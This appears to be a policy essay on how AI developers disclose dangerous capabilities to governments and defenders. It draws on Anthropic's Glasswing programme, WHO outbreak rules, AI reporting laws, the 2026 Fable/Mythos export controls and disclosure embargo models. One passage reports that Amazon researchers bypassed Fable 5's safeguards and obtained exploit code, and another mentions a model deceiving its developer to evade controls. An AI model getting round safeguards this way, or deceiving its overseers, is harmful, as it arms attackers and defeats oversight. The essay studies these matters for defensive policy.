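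Volunteers also have to deal with reports that turn out to be wrong or trivial. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that in May, Daniel Stenberg's team at curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, the project had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

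Since 26 October, curl, a widely used project, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. It has in effect given up the private stage of coordinated disclosure for those flaws.

VulnCheck calls Glasswing's results underwhelming. It counts 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and only 217 fixes. Cornelißen found that VulnCheck took its count of fixes from the status labels in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own total of 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers had patched. The larger figure is the better measure of the programme's results. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited just two of the 442 flaws. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have repaired them in time, and the count doesn't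 show which.

### Who gets the head start

Glasswing gave large companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they could learn to work with the model months before smaller rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic was choosing defenders from among its business partners. But these companies also maintain software that much of the world uses, such as Windows and Chrome, and their repairs protect people outside the programme. That benefit justifies a head start of weeks better than one of many months, because the urgent repairs come first and the commercial advantage keeps growing.

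In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written ten days after the launch, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie worried more about who had not been given access. They accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Models like Mythos work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel. Factory control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software resemble that data less. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could supply the missing expertise, so Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have access too.

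Every extra user makes a leak more likely, though, and outsiders got into Mythos on its first day. A hospital supplier could instead scan its own code and see only the results, an arrangement Anthropic began offering business customers in August. This answers much of the objection, because the supplier gets its list of flaws but nobody there can use the model to attack somebody else's equipment. The arrangement doesn't give academics the freedom to test the model in unusual ways, which Schneier and Lie also wanted.

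Defenders in other countries also had to wait. All 11 launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and Anthropic argued in its announcement that cyber capabilities like these were one more reason for the US and its allies to stay ahead in AI. TNW reported that it "took a standoff" for Europe to get access to Mythos. Starting near home has practical advantages, since a company can vet partners it already knows and talk to its own government quickly. Hospitals everywhere run much the same operating systems, so patches reach them too, but a local software maker outside the programme has to find its own flaws.

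Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. Schneier and Lie compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but not how many false alarms the model raised. If it raised thousands, experts would still have to sort through the results. Schneier and Lie also pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models, so it was unclear how much of an advance Mythos was. In June, after the first update, Schneier still thought there was "something fishy about the data" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

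Anthropic has answered part of this criticism. The UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks, which is better evidence of a jump in capability than a list of old bugs. The dashboard now shows that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, about 17%, and that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings.

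The most useful tool from vulnerability disclosure is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company publishes a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, calculated from the description, the affected project and the steps to reproduce the problem. Once the private period ends and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

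A matching hash shows that Anthropic had written this description by the time the hash appeared and hasn't changed it since. It can't show that the flaw is serious or even real. A developer could use the same method for other capability claims, for example by publishing the hash of a test report on the day it notifies a government and the report itself months later.

The partners' results are still almost impossible to check. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing what they found. Partners have good reasons to keep details of unpatched flaws private, but they could publish how many reports they received, how many were false alarms and how many they have fixed without helping attackers much.

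Google made a similar choice to Anthropic's on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and releasing it only on a restricted basis. Google has one advantage over Anthropic in that it maintains Chrome and Android and can repair them with its own model. Withholding a model does not by itself repair other defenders' software, so they depend on Google to share either the model or its findings.

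OpenAI has a vetted programme for security teams too. A maintainer who wants an early warning from all three companies has to deal with each separately, which is a good argument for a shared coordinator. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since it suggested in its April announcement that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this work.

### Dangers with no vendor and no patch

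Glasswing could follow the software disclosure model because Anthropic used one capability to find thousands of separate flaws. Each flaw was in a particular program, and most of those programs had someone who could fix them. But no one can patch the ability to find flaws, and Anthropic expected other developers to train similar models soon. A warning can only help people protect themselves before that happens.

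For other dangers, such as a model that can help somebody design a virus, the developer can't produce a list of repairs because there is no faulty code to report. People could still prepare, but the developer would need to warn different people from those who patch browsers and give them different information. The table suggests whom a developer might warn. It draws partly on the 2024 proposal, and no government has adopted these assignments.

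| Danger | Who could reduce the harm | What they could do with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Maintainers and network operators | Repair flaws and install patches faster |
| A new attack on a cipher | Standards agencies and companies that use the cipher | Stop using it or move to a stronger one |
| Help with biological weapons | DNA synthesis companies and health agencies | Screen orders more carefully, prepare tests and vaccines |
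| Large-scale manipulation | Online platforms and election officials | Look for automated campaigns and warn voters |
| Automated AI research | The developer itself and government testers | Tighten security and supervision, and test similar models |

These defenders also work at very different speeds. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, once they got to it. A new vaccine takes months at best, and redesigning how DNA companies screen orders may take just as long. The usual 90-day wait before disclosing a software flaw could therefore be far too short for a biological danger. But if a rival is six months behind, the developer can't give defenders much more time by keeping quiet.

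Secrecy is also harder to keep. A flaw report normally goes to one vendor, but a useful warning about biological design might have to reach every company that makes DNA to order, including companies in several countries and some that may have poor security. The developer could tell most of them only what to change in their screening and share the test results only with a few government laboratories.

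Developers can do much of this work before they have anything to report. The 2024 proposal recommends that they write a response plan for each dangerous capability, meet the relevant agencies regularly and rehearse crises with them. Each plan should name an office and a person for every row of the table and say how to reach them at weekends. For manipulation or automated research, the developer may struggle to name anyone outside the company who could do much in the first week. Discovering this while writing the plan leaves time to ask a government to give somebody the job.

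## Notifying governments, and the penalties that discourage it

A developer that wants to warn hospitals and network operators will usually need a government's help, because officials know many defenders the developer doesn't and can order some of them to act. Health ministries have had a duty to send similar warnings to WHO for almost two decades, and they have seen that a country can be penalized for sending one promptly.

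### How a state reports an outbreak

National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event. They use the four questions in Annex 2 to decide whether it may be an international emergency, and if so, they have another 24 hours to notify WHO. WHO should therefore learn of an outbreak no more than three days after the national government does. The state must then keep sending WHO laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.

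Political approval has to come within that deadline, as the health department's does under the UK government's protocol. If an AI company's lawyers and press office read every message to a government, they would need a similar time limit.

WHO also looks for outbreaks itself, in news reports, online posts and tips from doctors. When it finds a worrying one, it asks the state concerned to verify it. The state has 24 hours to reply and send whatever public health information it has. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that 66% of replies in 2022 arrived within 24 to 48 hours, so states probably miss the deadline fairly often. Still, a government that hopes to hide an outbreak knows that WHO may ask about it anyway, and that another country may detect an infected traveller and should report the case within 24 hours.

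A state that notifies WHO gets some confidentiality in return. WHO generally can't share the information with other states until it declares an international emergency, confirms that the disease is spreading across borders, or has evidence that local control measures are unlikely to work.

The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and changed these rules only slightly. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks up the changes. A state that lacks the information to complete its assessment "should" now consult WHO, rather than "may". Likewise, when a state refuses WHO's help and the danger is large, WHO "should", rather than "may", tell other states what it knows. Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, though most were only waiting for their parliaments to approve them. WHO still cannot fine a state for failing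 to notify it.

### Wuhan and South Africa

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a hospital in Wuhan, told local health officials about several patients with an unusual pneumonia. If the national government had heard that day and used all the time the regulations allow, it would have notified WHO by 30 December. Instead, WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and an alert on ProMED, a network that tracks disease reports. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, about a day late. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat.

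The delay in releasing the virus's genome was longer and probably did more harm. A researcher in Beijing had submitted a sequence to GenBank, a public database in the United States, on 28 December. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, never received them and didn't publish the sequence. Chinese government laboratories had the genome by 3 January, but the health authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released its own sequence anyway, and officials closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". China gave WHO the sequence on 12 January. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January, so they could have used the sequence a week earlier.

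WHO received the case report a few days late, and defenders got the information they needed most more than a week late. Like WHO on 3 January, a government that hears only that a model has "concerning cyber capabilities" knows that something is wrong but can't do much about it.

South Africa behaved very differently in November 2021. Its scientists noticed odd test results, sequenced the samples and found a heavily mutated variant. The country told WHO on 24 November and held a press conference the next day. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries that evening. European Union states and the United States followed on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Tourists cancelled trips at the start of the summer season, and scientists warned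 that the loss of flights was delaying deliveries of the chemicals they needed to study the variant.

The governments that imposed the bans were reasonably worried, because nobody yet knew how well vaccines would work against Omicron, and delaying its spread by even a week might have helped. But Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had notified anyone. Britain dropped its ban on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely in both countries.

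Under the regulations, a state that seriously disrupts travel must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but can't force it to. Negotiators argued over this article during the recent amendments but added only a role for WHO's director-general in helping the states concerned talk to each other.

The regulations therefore require countries to report but give very little protection to those that comply. China faced no penalty under them for answering late, while South Africa lost money within days of reporting promptly. That gives officials in other countries a reason to delay reporting the next variant. Executives of an AI company would have a similar reason to delay if telling a government led to a ban on their product while a rival that kept quiet could go on selling.

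### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws with reporting duties for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it closer to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act.

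| Rules | What starts the reporting | Who hears, and how fast | A dangerous ability found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Possibly, in a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | The state, within 72 hours | Not under the 72-hour rule, unless there is also an incident |
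| EU AI Act | A model that reaches the "systemic risk" class, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, within two weeks | The Commission learns that the model exists, but not necessarily what it can do |
| EU code of practice | A release, a material change in risk, or a serious incident | The Commission's AI Office: a report by the time of release, and incident reports within two to 15 days | Usually only at release |

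California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

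Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks without help. Nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't been stolen, so California's 15-day period doesn't start. The finding might appear in the developer's next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but that summary covers risks from the developer's own use of its models, and the danger to hospitals comes mainly from other people using them. The European Commission would probably already know about the model, because the developer can estimate the computing power before training begins. It would learn the details when the developer released the model in Europe. If the developer used the model only internally, the Act might not apply.

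The EU rules work better for a model that is already on sale. Under the code, a developer that discovers a new ability has to update its safety report if this undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The Commission can also demand information from a developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model they think is dangerous. These powers are the closest thing in AI law to WHO's use of unofficial reports, although the developer doesn't have to answer within a day.

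None of these laws requires a developer to report a dangerous capability within a few days of discovering it, and their shortest deadlines apply after something has gone wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that even President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results, didn't require them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. She proposes that staff at a hypothetical government-controlled project report at regular intervals, after every large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The same rules would suit private companies. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for a pause, which makes reporting less of a threat.

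The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so only its penalty might exceed the cost of a delayed launch.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law to override them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court blocks the laws or Congress overrides them.

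### Washington's voluntary framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision on a model still in development. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. This could give officials much more time than the 30 days before public release that PPC Land described.

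This is better than the state laws in one respect, because a developer can approach the government before anything has gone wrong and before it has a launch date. But the order covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help somebody design a biological virus wouldn't qualify. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. That could relieve some of the pressure on volunteers that Glasswing exposed, but it isn't meant for reports of AI capabilities.

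Section 3 also gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that they created one in practice. It says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for the text, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered or even who had access to it. Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two sources aren't independent. Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but keeping the rules secret is hard to defend because a developer that can't read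 them doesn't know what it is supposed to report.

### The two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

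On Friday 12 June 2026, officials called Anthropic. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), published that night.

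The two sides disagree about almost everything that happened in between. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". In the administration's account, officials told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new order, and the company then dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A second-hand account in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* falls between these versions: officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information without promising to pull the model.

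The government had a serious case. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable was the same model behind a set of safeguards, so a broad way around them would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found such a way. The Executive Brief reports that officials had also consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings. Its summary *White House export curbs on Anthropic's Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* adds that some feared a group linked to China had already gained access. If they were right, each day of discussion could have allowed irreversible damage, and three weeks without a new model was a modest loss.

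The public evidence supports Anthropic more than the government. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It later found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the other models were on sale, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testers, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish, but S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

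Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

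Critics objected to the method as much as the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary, because officials acted after the launch and without any agreed threshold. Dozens of security experts signed a letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility to Anthropic was the real motive. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. That argument is less convincing here, because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and had turned them off by midnight. The controls worked, but they also cut off millions of people whom the letter didn't mention.

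### GPT-5.6, and the comparison with travel bans

Less than two weeks later, on 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. It started the limited preview on 26 June and set the public release for 9 July, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). Stratfor reported that the company complied with the request but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

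The GPT-5.6 case is the closer parallel to South Africa. OpenAI told the government what its model could do and lost 13 days of sales because of the government's response. Anthropic's case is different because the warning came from Amazon, an outside tester, and officials say they acted because Anthropic was slow to respond. If the officials are right, the case gives other developers a good reason to respond quickly. If Anthropic's version is true, a company can cooperate with government testers for weeks before a launch and still lose its product within hours over a minor finding.

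The restrictions also had a better chance of working than the travel bans. Britain couldn't remove Omicron once infected passengers had landed, whereas a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But if other companies' models can do the same things, switching off one of them achieves little, much like closing the border to six countries when the variant is already in the Netherlands. A government should compare a model with its rivals before restricting it, or within a few days afterward if the restriction can't wait.

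So far, the delays don't seem to have stopped developers from talking to the government. OpenAI told the administration in August that Astra might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold, only a month after the GPT-5.6 delay. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and said it would notify them of serious ways around its safeguards. Just Security notes that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and fear of a repeat of 12 June is probably one motive here. But outsiders can't see which findings a developer has kept quiet. The temptation to keep quiet is greatest early on, when only a few employees know about a capability and no customer like Amazon could discover it by accident.

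Developers would have less reason to hide findings if a law limited what the government could do with a notification. For example, officials who restrict a model could have to give written reasons within 48 hours, as states must for travel bans, and the restriction could lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. A court could enforce these limits, whereas WHO cannot enforce its rules on travel bans. The Center for American Progress and Anthropic both accept that the government needs the power to block dangerous models, and want that power written into law. The think tank also wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a decision. It warns that under secret rules a president could give only one political party early access.

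### Employees who know first

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

The protection applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team who tests a model for hacking skills is probably covered, but a contractor, or an engineer on another team who happens to see the results, may not be. For the report itself, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the lower standard of a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would suit capability findings better, because an employee who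 has seen a model succeed in three tests out of ten may not be able to show a specific danger. She also proposes that a representative speak for an anonymous employee until the concern is resolved, so that management can't file it without acting.

The health regulations are a poor model for protecting sources, because WHO must tell the state where an unofficial report came from unless it has a good reason not to. A doctor in Li Wenliang's position would want sources kept confidential by default, and an AI researcher probably would too. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool. But an employee can report a breach only if the developer had a duty, and neither the Act nor the code clearly requires a company to disclose a new capability in a model it hasn't released.

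Warnings also need to reach the government quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US intelligence system from 1959 that gives urgent warnings priority over all other messages. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version would need technical staff available at all hours who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. Such staff might have spared both sides a good deal of trouble in June 2026.

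### What other governments learn

WHO confidentially passes outbreak warnings to all its member states when they need them to respond. No organisation does this for AI, so a government outside the United States depends on what American companies and officials choose to share. Britain is relatively well placed because the UK AISI tested Fable's safeguards before launch. The European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos only on 1 June, PPC Land reported, almost two months after American technology companies had it. Taken literally, the letter of 12 June would have barred British and European officials from the new models because they are foreign nationals.

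Conner considers it an open question whether the US framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the French or Indian government may not learn of a danger to its hospitals until American officials allow it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy looks at the framework from India's perspective and treats it as a matter of sovereignty as well as safety, because Washington used it within weeks to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. Governments that don't trust the framework have a reason to fund their own models, which would increase the number of developers to monitor.

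Britain has proposed a partial remedy. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a sensible place to try this because its members include the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. But it has no permanent staff, so somebody else would have to receive the reports.

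The wording of the disclosure rule will matter more than the forum. If "risks" includes a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the compact would cover what the state laws and the EU rules mostly miss. Negotiators could borrow the 24-hour deadline and the promise of confidentiality from the health regulations. They would also have to settle what governments may do to a company or country that reports first, a question health negotiators have still not settled after Omicron.

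## How long to wait, and what to do when word leaks

A developer that has privately warned a government and the main defenders still has to decide when to tell everyone else. Each extra day gives defenders more time for repairs. But people who haven't been warned stay exposed without knowing it, and somebody may leak the news or make the same discovery. Security researchers have argued about this trade-off for decades, and they usually wait a fixed number of days before going public.

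### Deadlines for software flaws

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing an established technical standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Since 2021, if the vendor releases a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero has held back the technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install it.

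A rigid deadline can do harm. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, and Microsoft complained that this could hurt its customers. A month later Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that are about to release a fix.

The main argument for deadlines is that vendors work faster when they expect publication. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch on any given day rose nearly two and a half times. This measures the effect of publication, not of a deadline, but a vendor that would hurry after publication has good reason to hurry before a date it knows. Project Zero's experience also supports this argument. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022)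 reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws the team reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though some of that improvement may have had other causes.

AI companies that find flaws in other people's software have different policies on how long to wait before disclosing them. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 sets no fixed deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more flaws, including more complicated ones that would take longer to fix. Anthropic kept the 90-day deadline but waits around 45 days after a patch, compared with Project Zero's 30. But deadlines can do little to hurry volunteers who have more reports than they have time to handle, as some of Glasswing's open-source maintainers did.

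Project Zero made a more promising change in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor's name, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice is mainly for companies that build products on other people's code and often learn too late that a fix exists. An AI developer could similarly wait a short time before saying that a capability exists and longer before explaining how it works.

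### How soon somebody else finds it

A private period is only useful while nobody else has made the discovery, and two 2017 studies of software flaws give very different estimates of how long that lasts. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, along with working attacks for them. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied over 4,300 flaws, mostly from the public records of browsers and other open-source software. They estimated that people independently rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

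Both could be right, because the samples differ. RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep, and could count a rediscovery only if somebody disclosed it. Browsers and phones attract many researchers who search the same code and report what they find. If the daily risk is constant, RAND's figure works out at about 0.016% a day and the Android figure at about 0.25%, which is 15 times higher.

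These estimates describe people searching for flaws, but AI developers now search with similar models, often for the same things. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI then released its own, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Both companies also had versions for the proof checker Lean.

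OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published as soon as it saw Anthropic's, or its model may have worked faster once it was clear that a proof existed. In either case, Anthropic could not have counted on several months without a rival proof. A famous theorem is an unusually obvious target, so other capabilities may stay exclusive for longer. But somebody matched part of Anthropic's work on HAWK, a little-known signature scheme, within a week of its announcement.

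### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known embargo in computer security, on the Spectre and Meltdown design flaws in processors, lasted seven months and ended six days early. The flaws let one program read memory belonging to another, including passwords. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Because the repairs involved processors, operating systems and cloud services, the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018, much longer than Project Zero usually allows. During the embargo, other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, found the flaws independently.

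The repairs gave the secret away because Linux developers work in public. Outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down and that they hadn't convincingly explained. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted a message explaining why the company's processors didn't need the change. The Register reported on 2 January that Intel chips had a serious design flaw. Google and the other researchers published the next day, explaining that press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of an attack.

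Publishing early was the right decision, because most of the large companies had fixes ready or nearly ready and attackers now knew where to look. Defenders who had not been told in advance fared worse. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, and smaller cloud companies and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the news. CERT/CC first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon withdrew that advice. The long embargo did not guarantee good fixes either. Later that month Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it was making computers restart.

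Arora, Nandkumar and Telang described part of this problem in their 2006 paper *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* When a vendor patched a flaw that wasn't publicly known, attacks rose sharply and then declined. Defenders who make visible repairs in effect announce the problem, so an embargo has to end soon after those repairs begin.

### A simple model of the wait

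The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose defenders complete their repairs at a steady rate m, so that each day a fraction m of those still unprotected finish. Suppose also that the news has a constant chance r of escaping on any day, through a leak or a rediscovery. The developer plans to publish after T days but has to publish at once if the news escapes. On average, the share of defenders who have finished when the public hears is:

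m/(m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r)T))

The second factor approaches 1 as the planned wait gets longer, so the average share cannot exceed m/(m + r). If half the defenders finish within 30 days, m is 0.0231. The table shows the result for three values of r, the lowest of which is the Android rediscovery rate.

| Planned wait | News escapes at 0.25% a day | At 1% a day | At 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 27% | 26% | 20% |
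| 30 days | 48% | 44% | 28% |
| 90 days | 81% | 66% | 32% |
| No limit | 90% | 70% | 32% |

At 1% a day, a 90-day plan protects far more defenders than a 14-day plan, but waiting forever would add only four percentage points. At 5% a day, nearly all the benefit comes in the first month. Helping defenders work faster protects more of them than waiting longer does. If half could finish in 15 days instead of 30, a 90-day plan at the 1% rate would protect 82% of defenders.

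Glasswing's open-source maintainers were much slower than the model assumes. By November they had patched at most 40% of the flaws reported to them by May. That gives an m of about 0.003. With a 1% daily chance of escape, a 90-day wait would then protect only about 16%.

The model leaves out the cost of keeping the public unwarned. A hospital that doesn't know about a danger can't disconnect a machine, make extra backups or watch for an attack. One way to include this is to give each day of silence a cost c, measured in the same units as the benefit. If c is 0.01, a day of silence does as much harm as leaving 1% of defenders unprotected. The best planned wait is then:

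T = ln(m/c)/m

If m is 0.0231, the developer should wait 66 days when the daily cost, c, is 0.005, 36 days when it is 0.01, and six days when it is 0.02. If c is larger than m, the developer should publish immediately.

Surprisingly, r drops out of this formula. A leak ends the wait whatever the developer planned, so the plan matters only on days when nothing has leaked yet. On each of those days, the developer only has to compare the benefit of one more day of repairs with the harm of one more day of silence. A higher risk of leaks makes any embargo less useful, but it isn't by itself a reason to choose a shorter one. The wait should be shorter if the developer thinks an attacker may already have the capability, because the expected harm from each day of silence is then greater.

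Nobody can measure c precisely. The model also treats a power station and a hobby website as equal, assumes that a leak tells the public as much as a proper announcement would, and stops counting at publication. Arora and colleagues found that repairs speed up then, so leaving out that period makes long waits look better than they are.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic tried a short embargo in November 2026, and word got out before it ended. Unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two US cryptography standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both standards depend on lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. It protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions.

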